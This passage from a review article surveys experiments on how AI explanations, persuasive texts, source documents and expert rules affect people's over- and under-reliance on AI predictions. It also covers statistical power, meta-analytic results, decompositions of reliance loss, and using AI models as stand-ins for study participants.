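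**Choosing what to show.** Li and colleagues then built a program that selects analyses for each case. It begins by estimating the right answer, which the researchers call the target decision. To do this, it combines the AI's prediction with a guess at what the person would have decided alone, because such combinations are often more accurate than either. A model of human behaviour, trained on the people who had read the analyses one at a time, then estimates how each analysis would affect the person's choice:

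gain = log(chance of choosing the target after reading ÷ chance before reading).

If an analysis would raise the chance from 40% to 50%, the gain is log(1.25), or about 0.22. An analysis that would lower the chance has a negative gain. The program picks the analysis with the highest expected total gain, including gains from analyses it could show afterwards, and stops when no further analysis would help.

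The researchers tested this on another 447 people for income and 397 for reoffending, divided among six conditions. Over-reliance was significantly lower with the selected analyses than with the prediction alone (p = 0.028 for income and 0.002 for reoffending). It was also lower than with all the analyses, a random order or an order based on feature importance. Under-reliance did not differ significantly between the selected analyses and any of these conditions. Accuracy was significantly higher than with the prediction alone for income (p < 0.001), but the researchers report no such gain for reoffending. The article shows the averages only in plots, and the p-values don't measure how large the benefits were.

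People saw about three analyses per income case with the program and five without it. The selected analyses still helped more when everyone saw about the same number, so reading less was not the main reason for the benefit.

The program worked largely by showing people reasons to doubt the AI. The researchers had asked GPT-4 for reasons supporting the AI's prediction, but some of its analyses gave reasons against it. When the target decision differed from the prediction, only 11% of the analyses shown for income and 15% of those for reoffending supported the AI. When the two matched, 64% and 69% did. If the AI predicted a high income, for example, the program might encourage agreement by mentioning a professional occupation, or discourage it by mentioning a divorce.

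This could reduce over-reliance even if nobody checked anything, because the program may have persuaded people to choose an answer that was more often right. No group saw the target decision, so we can't tell whether the analyses worked better than a plain warning that the AI was probably wrong. Li and colleagues also warn that somebody could use the same method to steer judges towards harsher decisions about particular groups.

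### Persuasive explanations and level accuracy

In the study by Marusich and colleagues, GPT-4o both made the predictions and explained them. The 320 participants judged either incomes or whether a secondary school student would pass a course. GPT-4o was wrong on roughly a quarter of the income cases and a third of the student cases. For each task, 40 people saw the prediction alone, and three other groups of 40 saw it with a neutral, persuasive or propaganda-style explanation. Each participant made 20 decisions and learned the right answer after each one.

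The type of explanation accounted for less than 1% of the variation in accuracy (p = 0.44) and about 3% of the variation in how often people followed the AI (p = 0.03). People followed the AI more often when they saw a neutral explanation than when they saw only the prediction, and this difference was statistically significant. Persuasive explanations produced a slightly smaller increase that was not quite significant, and propaganda had even less effect, perhaps because people found it unconvincing.

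If an AI is right 70% of the time and people follow five percentage points more of both its right and its wrong predictions, their accuracy would rise by two points. Accuracy would stay level only if the increase for wrong predictions were more than twice the increase for right ones.

Much of the extra reliance was on wrong predictions. Reliance on these rose at least as much as reliance on right ones, so people became worse at telling the two apart. This fits the persuasion hypothesis, but the researchers had not planned to analyze right and wrong predictions separately, and they give no significance test for the result. Accuracy stayed level, but that is weak support for the hypothesis, since an experiment of this size could easily miss a gain of two points.

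GPT-4o was no longer a current model when the study ended. Marusich and colleagues gave the same prompts to GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 and found broadly similar differences between the neutral and persuasive texts. They expect people to respond similarly to the newer models' texts but did not test this.

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports that language models were very effective at persuading people on scientific reasoning questions, even when arguing for false answers. Outside feedback about past answers may offer some protection. People who received it relied more on an adviser that had been helpful before than on one that had not, though they were far from perfect at distinguishing between the two.

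### Written reasons and highlights for tutors

*AI Knows Best?* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) came closer to testing expert knowledge, because its language model was given guidelines for the task. After studying the same guidelines, 47 trained tutors and 48 other people judged whether a tutor had praised a student effectively. Effective praise is specific and credits the student's effort, so "good job" does not qualify. GPT-4 labelled each response as effective or not, using the guidelines and four examples. It also wrote its reasons and highlighted the words that met the guidelines.

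Each person judged 20 responses in each of five conditions, in an order that varied between people. The AI was wrong on four of every 20.

| Shown | Wrong labels followed (tutors / others) | Right labels rejected (tutors / others) | Correct judgements (tutors / others) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 52% / 54% | 25% / 22% | 70% / 71% |
| Label only | 66% / 76% | 21% / 13% | 70% / 74% |
| Label and highlights | 65% / 79% | 20% / 10% | 71% / 76% |
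| Label and written reasons | 75% / 80% | 16% / 12% | 73% / 75% |
| Label and both | 72% / 84% | 16% / 8% | 73% / 77% |

The first row shows how often people agreed or disagreed with the AI's label without having seen it. They made more than half of the same errors as the AI on their own, so the AI did not cause all of the apparent over-reliance.

Averaged over both groups, written reasons raised over-reliance by about six percentage points and cut under-reliance by about three (p = 0.004 for each). The AI was right four times in five, so accuracy rose by only about one point, which was not significant. Highlights had no significant effect on over-reliance, under-reliance or accuracy. They may be less persuasive because they show which words the AI marked as important without giving an argument for a conclusion. But people typically took 10 to 13 seconds per response with either highlights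 or written reasons, compared with six or seven with the label alone.

**Tutors and others.** Without AI, the tutors were no more accurate than the other participants. Across the four conditions with AI, the tutors followed about 70% of the wrong labels and 82% of the right ones, while the others followed 80% and 89%. The tutors were more cautious but hardly better at telling right labels from wrong ones. Because the AI was right 80% of the time, this caution made them about four points less accurate than the others. If the AI had been right only half the time, the same behaviour would have made them about one point more accurate.

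The two groups did not differ significantly when they saw written reasons without highlights. Over-reliance was higher with these reasons than with the label alone, by nine points among tutors and four points among the others. The reasons may have made the tutors less cautious, but Chen and colleagues do not report a test of whether the increases differed. The tutors were aged 18 to 29, so they probably had limited experience.

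The study shows that people who have learned the experts' criteria can still become more likely to accept an error when a language model uses those criteria to explain it. Because every participant knew the guidelines, the study can't show whether knowing them reduced this effect.

### Documents instead of arguments

If the checking hypothesis is right, it should help to give people something to compare with the AI's answer, such as the documents behind it. In the fact-checking study by Warren and colleagues, every participant could open the documents and only the explanations varied, so the study does not compare documents with explanations. Qwen2.5-14B, a mid-sized open model, judged eight claims and got half wrong. It also wrote the explanations, which the researchers lightly edited.

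| Explanation | People | Wrong verdicts used | Right verdicts used | Opened every document |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasons for the verdict | 69 | 39% | 76% | 57% |
| Reasons for the AI's certainty or doubt | 70 | 32% | 71% | 55% |
| None | 69 | 36% | 73% | 83% |

The type of explanation had no significant effect on how often people used the AI's verdicts (p = 0.16). Unlike in the tutoring study, written reasons did not clearly increase over-reliance. The documents may have prevented an increase, but the study had no group without them, so it can't show whether they did. The explanations also quoted or summarised the documents, which may have made errors easier to find.

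People given explanations were less likely to open every document, which suggests that they partly used the explanations instead of reading. Documents can also persuade people who don't check them properly. The researchers hid the documents' publishers, but some participants still took statistics as a sign that a source was respectable.

The over-reliance rates here are hard to compare with the tutors' higher rates, because these participants chose between using the AI's verdict and doing more research. Anyone unsure could choose more research without having to identify the right answer. In early trials, the researchers asked people to judge the claims true or false, and found that they often concentrated on the documents and neglected the AI.

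Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) directly compared documents with explanations in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*. They assigned 80 people to five conditions and gave each person 20 claims. One group saw ten Wikipedia passages for each claim, and another saw an explanation by GPT-3.5, an older model whose verdicts were wrong 22% of the time.

| Shown | Accuracy on all claims | When GPT-3.5 was right | When GPT-3.5 was wrong |
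|---|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 59% | 61% | 49% |
| Wikipedia passages | 73% | 79% | 54% |
| GPT-3.5's explanation | 74% | 87% | 35% |

People had almost the same overall accuracy with the passages as with the explanations, but those with explanations did much worse when GPT-3.5 was wrong. People with explanations took one minute per claim, compared with two and a half for those with passages. With only 16 people in each group, the exact figures are uncertain.

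The comparison also favours the passages because people who saw them did not see GPT-3.5's verdict. Some of the explanation group's errors may have come from the verdict rather than the argument. A fourth group saw both the passages and the explanation, including its verdict, and over-relied less than the group with the explanation alone, which is better evidence that the passages helped people check the claims. A fifth group read GPT-3.5's arguments for and against each claim. This also reduced over-reliance, but neither the fourth nor the fifth group was more accurate overall than people who had only the passages.

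Whether explanations or passages help more on average depends on the model's accuracy. Compared with passages, explanations raised people's accuracy by eight points when GPT-3.5 was right and lowered it by 19 when it was wrong. If people behaved the same way with other models, they would be more accurate with explanations whenever the model was right more than about 70% of the time (19 ÷ 27). With a model that was right 95% of the time, the advantage would be nearly seven points, though people would still miss most of its errors.

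In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) showed 308 people text from ChatGPT and Perplexity, and varied independently whether it included explanations and links to sources. Links reduced reliance on wrong answers, but explanations did not. Links also increased reliance on right answers, though less than explanations did. Warren and colleagues point out that participants opened a link only 22% to 28% of the time, and that the researchers had checked the sources for accuracy. The benefit may therefore depend on the quality of the sources, and some of it may have come from seeing a credible source named.

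### When model-written reasons did better than expert ones

Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, compared reasons written by a language model with reasons from an expert source. They gave 80 university students ten logical reasoning questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. ChatGPT-5 supplied the answers, and the researchers picked questions so that it was right on six of the ten. Each condition had 20 students.

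| Shown with the AI's answer | Right answers followed | AI's errors corrected | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Expert source's reasons | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| ChatGPT-5's reasons | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| ChatGPT-5's stated probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

Reasons written by ChatGPT-5 helped students follow the AI's right answers and correct its wrong ones, as the checking hypothesis predicts. Students given these reasons were significantly more accurate than every other group, and were the only group to exceed the AI's accuracy of 60%. They still left more than half of the AI's errors uncorrected.

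The task probably explains much of the difference from the income and tutoring studies. An LSAT question contains everything needed to answer it, so a student can check each reason against the text. ChatGPT-5 was also prompted to comment on all four options, so students could use its comments to compare them instead of reading a defence of one.

The result doesn't show that ChatGPT-5 reasons better than experts do. The expert reasons for the correct answers came from a commercial preparation guide, and researchers in an earlier study had shortened them to at most two sentences. The guide didn't explain the incorrect options, so the researchers wrote those explanations themselves.

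Cohen and colleagues found no such benefit when 100 other students had to identify the missing panel in visual puzzles. Adding written explanations by Claude 3.7 Sonnet to an AI's answer did not improve the students' accuracy. They corrected 16% of the AI's errors with these explanations and 37.5% when they saw probabilities, but the differences between conditions were not statistically significant (p = 0.055). In another study, with 27 students, explanations made students more confident but no more accurate.

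In *Characterizing Rhetorical Misalignment in Decision-Making with Language Models* (Cheng, Chan and colleagues, 2026), 162 people who reported medical training answered questions from the American medical licensing exam, then read a language model's analysis and answered again. The analyses came from eight models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and were wrong in 35% of cases. Participants' accuracy rose from 45.7% to 57.5%. When they had been right and the model was wrong, they switched to a wrong answer only 10% of the time. Under-reliance was the larger problem, because participants who had been wrong switched to the right answer only 36% of the time when the model was right.

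No group saw the models' answers without the analyses, so the study can't separate the effect of the wording from that of the answer. Participants' accounts suggest that both mattered. In 59% of the accounts that Cheng and colleagues classified, people deferred to the AI as a reliable or expert source. Others responded to a particular detail. One participant first answered a question about earwax correctly, partly because the patient reported hearing well. The participant switched to a wrong answer after the model's analysis suggested that the wax might be causing undiagnosed hearing loss.

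## What these experiments cannot show

Many of the comparisons in this research showed no statistically significant difference. A small experiment can easily miss a useful gain, so such a result does not show that an explanation or alert had no effect.

### What 60 people can reveal

The power of an experiment is the chance that it will give a significant result if there is a real effect of a certain size. Researchers usually aim for 80%. They often express the effect in standard deviations, where one standard deviation is roughly the typical distance between a person's score and the average. With n people in each of two groups, the smallest difference that gives 80% power is about

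d = (1.96 + 0.84) × √(2/n).

The square root is the typical size of the chance error in the measured difference. A difference is significant if it is at least 1.96 times this error, and the extra 0.84 ensures that 80% of experiments reach that threshold.

Dikmen's experiment had 60 participants in three groups. If the groups were equal, each had 20 people, and the smallest effect the experiment had an 80% chance of detecting was d = 2.8 × √0.1, or about 0.9 standard deviations. Suppose participants' accuracy has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. The domain knowledge would then have to raise accuracy by about nine points to give that 80% chance. If the real gain were three points, the chance would be only about 15%. If the two groups being compared scored exactly the same, the true effect could still plausibly be anywhere from a six-point loss to a six-point gain.

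Combining the two groups that had domain knowledge increases statistical power a little. Comparing 40 people with 20 gives an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.8 standard deviations, and a lower chance of detecting a smaller one. *The effects of domain knowledge on trust in explainable AI* found no change in overall investing performance, but this is weak evidence that the knowledge was useless.

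Small samples also exaggerate the effects they detect. When a group of 40 people is compared with a group of 20, a difference must be at least 0.55 standard deviations to be significant. If domain knowledge reduced reliance on wrong advice by 0.3 standard deviations, any experiment of this size that found a significant reduction would overstate the effect by more than 80%. The drop in over-reliance at Waterloo may be real but smaller than measured.

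Having each person make more decisions reduces the effect of luck on their score but doesn't remove the differences between people, so the main remedy is to recruit more people. *It makes you think* (2025), a study of AI-assisted office work, had 12 people per condition. That gave it 80% power only for differences of at least 1.2 standard deviations, and the differences it measured were below 0.5. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026) gives 130 people per group as the number needed to detect a difference of 0.35. For an experiment on explaining credit decisions to consumers, Britain's Financial Conduct Authority planned on needing 2,215 people in each of four groups to detect a rise in correct judgements from 50% to 55% (*Annex. Credit where credit is due*, 2025).

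A small experiment can still detect a very large effect. With 20 students per group, Cohen and colleagues found a significant 17-point advantage for ChatGPT-5's reasons over the expert source's on law school questions. But they did no power calculation in advance and advise caution about their null results.

### The average over many experiments

A meta-analysis combines the results of many experiments and can detect much smaller effects than any one of them. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combined 33 studies in which people chose between right and wrong answers. It compared people given an AI's predictions with explanations to people given no support, and to people given the predictions alone.

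| AI with explanations compared with | Participants | Average gain in accuracy, in standard deviations | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| No support | 4,589 | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 |
| AI alone | 7,706 | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 |

If accuracy has a standard deviation of 10 points, these gains are about five points and just under one point. Most of the benefit therefore comes from the AI's predictions. An experiment would need about 1,900 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting the smaller gain, 0.09 standard deviations.

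Even this small gain may be an overestimate. Haag rated each study's risk of bias with a standard checklist for randomised trials. The most common problem was that researchers hadn't explained how they assigned people to groups or checked that the groups were similar. Explanations brought a gain over AI alone of 0.05 in studies with a low risk of bias, 0.11 in those with some concerns and 0.28 in those with a high risk. These differences were significant (p = 0.02), although only four studies were in the high-risk group. Without those four, the average gain fell to 0.07 and was no longer significant (p = 0.06).

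When AI support was compared with no support, the gain was larger in studies with a low risk of bias (0.62) than in those with some concerns (0.37), so poor methods probably don't explain the benefit of AI support as a whole.

In a meta-analysis, Haag found no significant difference between types of explanation (p = 0.49) and concluded that type alone does not systematically affect performance. But counterfactuals could still be noticeably better or worse than feature importance. Compared with AI alone, the gain was 0.11 for feature importance, 0.07 for examples and −0.02 for counterfactuals, and the confidence interval for counterfactuals runs from −0.26 to 0.21.

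None of these types adds expert knowledge, so the meta-analysis provides a baseline for expert rules but doesn't estimate their effect. It also measures only accuracy, not reliance. Haag excluded experiments in which the same people worked under several conditions, as they did in the skin cancer studies.

### Relying too much or on the wrong cases

When people score below what they could have achieved with an AI's help, accuracy alone doesn't show why. In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Ziyang Guo and three colleagues divide the shortfall into reliance loss, which comes from following the AI too often or too rarely overall, and discrimination loss, which comes from following it on the wrong cases.

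Both parts concern cases where the AI disagrees with the person's first answer. In the 100-case example from the beginning, the AI and the person were both right on 50 cases and both wrong on nine. They disagreed on the other 41, where the AI was right on 20 and the person on 21. Suppose that 20 of these 41 applicants are salaried and 21 are self-employed, and that the AI is right about 16 of the salaried applicants but four of the self-employed ones.

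An ideal decision-maker who knew these chances would follow the AI on the salaried applicants and the person on the others, making 50 + 16 + 17 = 83 correct decisions. The researchers then calculate how many decisions the same ideal decision-maker would get right if forced to follow the AI as often as the real participants did. The drop from 83 to that score is the reliance loss. Any remaining gap between that score and the participants' own is the discrimination loss.

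| | Without rules | With rules |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreements in which people followed the AI (of 41) | 22 | 10 |
| Best possible score | 83 | 83 |
| Best possible score when following the AI that often | 81.8 | 77 |
| Actual score | 75 | 75 |
| Reliance loss | 1.2 | 6 |
| Discrimination loss | 6.8 | 2 |

The two groups were equally accurate, but for different reasons. People without rules followed the AI about as often as they should have, but on the wrong applicants. People with rules were better at choosing when to follow the AI but did so too seldom. Telling them how accurate the AI is might help, while people without rules need a way to tell the AI's good predictions from its bad ones.

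The researchers applied this method to three published experiments. In one, Bansal and colleagues had found that explanations did not improve people's answers to law school questions, and suspected that people relied on the AI too much. The reanalysis confirmed that people followed the AI too often, but nearly all of the loss in performance came from following it on the wrong questions. In another experiment, on fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than the participants that even an ideal decision-maker would have gained little from their judgement, so no explanation could have made the person and the AI together much better than the AI alone.

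The third experiment asked people to predict whether defendants would be arrested again. Those who answered before seeing the AI's advice had a lower reliance loss than those who saw it from the start, but a slightly higher discrimination loss. Asking people to answer first may therefore change the behaviour that researchers use this two-stage design to measure.

Researchers can't easily estimate how well an ideal decision-maker could do. If every case is different, they can't observe how often the AI is right on cases of exactly the same kind. In their main analysis, Guo and colleagues in effect let the ideal decision-maker know the outcomes, which gives an upper limit on the best score. In lending, this would count a default caused by bad luck as a failure to tell good borrowers from bad ones. The researchers report that their conclusions held under a more cautious estimate, which they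 made by grouping similar cases.

### One name for different mistakes

Raees and Papangelis found three definitions of appropriate reliance in the 22 studies they reviewed. Ten studies used the "traditional view", which compares the final decision with the AI's advice and ignores the person's first answer. Ten used the relative measures that Schemmer and colleagues introduced. The other two used a dominance view, in which researchers ask whether the AI moved the person towards the right answer or away from it.

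The table applies these definitions to people in the 100-case example who decided without rules.

| First answer, AI advice, final answer | Cases | Traditional view | Relative measures | Dominance view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong, right, right | 13 | Appropriate reliance | Correct AI reliance | Beneficial over-reliance |
| Wrong, wrong, wrong | 9 | Over-reliance | Not counted | Detrimental reliance |
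| Right, wrong, wrong | 9 | Over-reliance | Incorrect AI reliance | Detrimental over-reliance |

The same people over-relied on the AI in 18 cases under the traditional view, nine by the relative measures and 22 under the dominance view. In 13 of those 22 cases, following the AI corrected a mistake.

Raees and Papangelis also list domain knowledge among the factors that made reliance on AI less appropriate. They base this on a single study. That study tested whether people could tell an AI's correct explanations from incorrect ones, so it is not evidence that adding expert rules does harm.

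The participants also limit what the studies can show. Twenty of the 22 studies used novices, and seven simulated the AI instead of building one. About 45% set tasks that had nothing to do with the participants' expertise. An expert rule may be new to a novice, but a loan officer already knows it and may even know when to ignore it.

### Why results may not transfer

Cohen and colleagues tested similar kinds of support on two tasks, and the kinds ranked differently on each. Students who saw the AI's probabilities for each answer were the most accurate group on visual puzzles (60.5%), although their lead was not statistically significant. On law school questions, students who saw the probabilities were the least accurate, and ChatGPT-5's reasons helped most.

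The results for the two tasks may differ because written reasons suit a verbal task better than a visual one. But the researchers also used a different AI model for each task. The puzzle model often spread its probabilities over several answers, which could warn students that it was unsure, while ChatGPT-5 often gave a very high probability to a wrong answer. Cohen and colleagues say they can't separate the effect of the task from that of the model. Their participants were also all university students with a background in science or engineering.

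Lending differs from answering law school questions and assessing skin lesions because nobody can prove in advance that an applicant will default. Results from law school questions are therefore a poor guide to how written reasons would affect loan decisions. Results from loan decisions may also not hold for skin lesions, because a clinician can check the lesion for the criterion the AI has named.

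### Losses, repetition and false alarms

In the investment game by Bauer, von Zahn and Hinz, participants risked only money that the researchers had provided. People risking their own savings might study a red-flag alert more carefully, or refuse every loan that carries one.

**Repeated use.** Raees and Papangelis note that studies mostly measure one-off interactions. After a few hundred loans, a lender may have memorized the expert rules and no longer need the alerts, or may have stopped reading them. The lender may also lose the habit of assessing applicants without help, an effect researchers rarely measure. A session of 10 or 20 loans can't show which of these will happen.

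**False and frequent alerts.** The lending experiments did not vary how often alerts were wrong. Suppose an alert appears on 60% of the loans that will default and 20% of those that will be repaid. At LendingClub's default rate of 10.9%, 1,000 loans would produce about 65 correct alerts and 178 false ones, so 27% of alerts would be correct. In an experiment where half of the loans default, 75% of alerts would be correct. Participants would have good reason to trust these alerts, but real lenders might learn to ignore them because most would be false.

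Adding more rules makes false alerts more common. If each of ten unrelated rules flags 10% of good loans, about 65% of good loans will get at least one alert. Real rules overlap, so the figure would be lower. Frequent alerts might also lead people to disagree with the algorithm too often, which Lu told ASU News made loan decisions worse.

An alert may repeat a rule the model already uses. For example, if a model predicts default whenever debt payments exceed 40% of an applicant's income, an alert based on the same limit will appear only beside predictions of default. It can't expose any wrong approvals, which are the expensive mistakes, and the lack of an alert on those loans may reassure the lender. When the model wrongly rejects an applicant with heavy debts, the alert will make the mistake look better supported.

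How useful an expert rule appears in an experiment thus depends on which mistakes the AI makes. If the researchers choose mistakes that break the rule, people who know the rule can catch them. But a model trained on many past loans has probably already learned the obvious rules, so its remaining mistakes are likely ones the rules don't cover. Before recruiting participants, researchers could check how many of the model's actual errors the rules flag.

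The FCA experiment cannot show how well people catch AI errors when they are rare, because three of the five credit decisions that participants judged contained an AI error. One decision rested on incorrect data, one gave too much weight to a single feature, and one ignored a relevant feature. If an AI is wrong on only 5% of loans, a batch of ten has about a 60% chance of containing no errors. Participants who often meet errors have a reason to stay alert, but people who check for weeks and find nothing may stop checking.

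Experimenters have a practical reason to make AI errors common. If 60 people each make 20 decisions with an AI that is wrong 40% of the time, they have 480 chances to follow bad advice. If the AI were wrong 5% of the time, they would have only 60, an average of one per person, and any estimate of over-reliance would be very imprecise.

### AI models as stand-ins for participants

If large human experiments are too expensive, researchers could ask AI models to play the participants. In *Beyond Proxy Metrics*, Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (2026) tested this with 14 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. They gave the models tasks and explanations adapted from five earlier experiments with people, then checked whether the models ranked the conditions in the same order as people had. On a scale from −1 (the reverse order) to 1 (the same order), the models averaged 0.65 across all five experiments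 and 0.67 on the one about reliance.

The reliance figure is less impressive than it looks because it comes from ranking only three conditions. People judged incomes with no AI advice, with advice plus feature importance, and with advice plus similar examples. They were most accurate with examples and least accurate with feature importance. Only six orders are possible, and half of them score 0.5 or more, so a model that ranked the conditions at random would score at least 0.5 half the time. Four of the 14 models reproduced the human order exactly, and nine scored 0.5 by swapping two neighbouring conditions.

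No condition showed the AI's advice without an explanation, so this test can't isolate what explanations add. It also ranks the conditions by accuracy, so a model could match the human ranking without following wrong advice in the cases where people do.

Kenny and colleagues explain when a ranking should survive even if a model's scores differ from people's. Let h be people's average score in a condition and e the amount by which the model's score differs from it. The order of conditions A and B is certain to be the same if

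|e_A − e_B| < |h_A − h_B|.

Suppose people are right 71% of the time with expert rules and 70% without them, while a model standing in for them scores 84% with the rules and 85% without. The model's scores are 13 and 15 points too high. Because these errors differ by more than the one-point gap between the human scores, the model ranks the two conditions in the wrong order. Explanations add only about 0.09 standard deviations on average, so a model's errors would have to be almost identical in every condition for it to rank them correctly. Kenny and colleagues say the method is most reliable when the differences in human performance are large.

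Expert rules pose a further problem. A capable model has already learned that heavy debt raises the risk of default, so reading that rule can't inform it as it would a novice. AI advice also had little room to improve the models' scores in a second, text-based version of the reliance task, because they did so well without help. The researchers left that version out of their main results.

Kenny and colleagues recommend using models to supplement tests with people. A lender with 20 possible wordings for an alert could use models to screen out the least promising ones and test the rest on people. This seems reasonable if the wordings differ a lot, though it might eliminate a wording that only novices would find helpful.

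In *This human study did not involve human subjects*, Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026) distinguish between trying to make models interchangeable with people and correcting the models' answers with human data. They favour correction for estimating effects, because it keeps the estimate valid under explicit assumptions. In a simplified example, 1,000 simulated investors gain six points from expert rules. In a smaller experiment with real people, the gain is two points where the simulation predicted five. The researchers subtract this three-point error from the six points and estimate a gain of three. If the simulated answers follow the real ones closely, this estimate is more precise than one from the small experiment alone. However, to correct a simulation of false alerts or months of use, researchers would need data from people working under those conditions.
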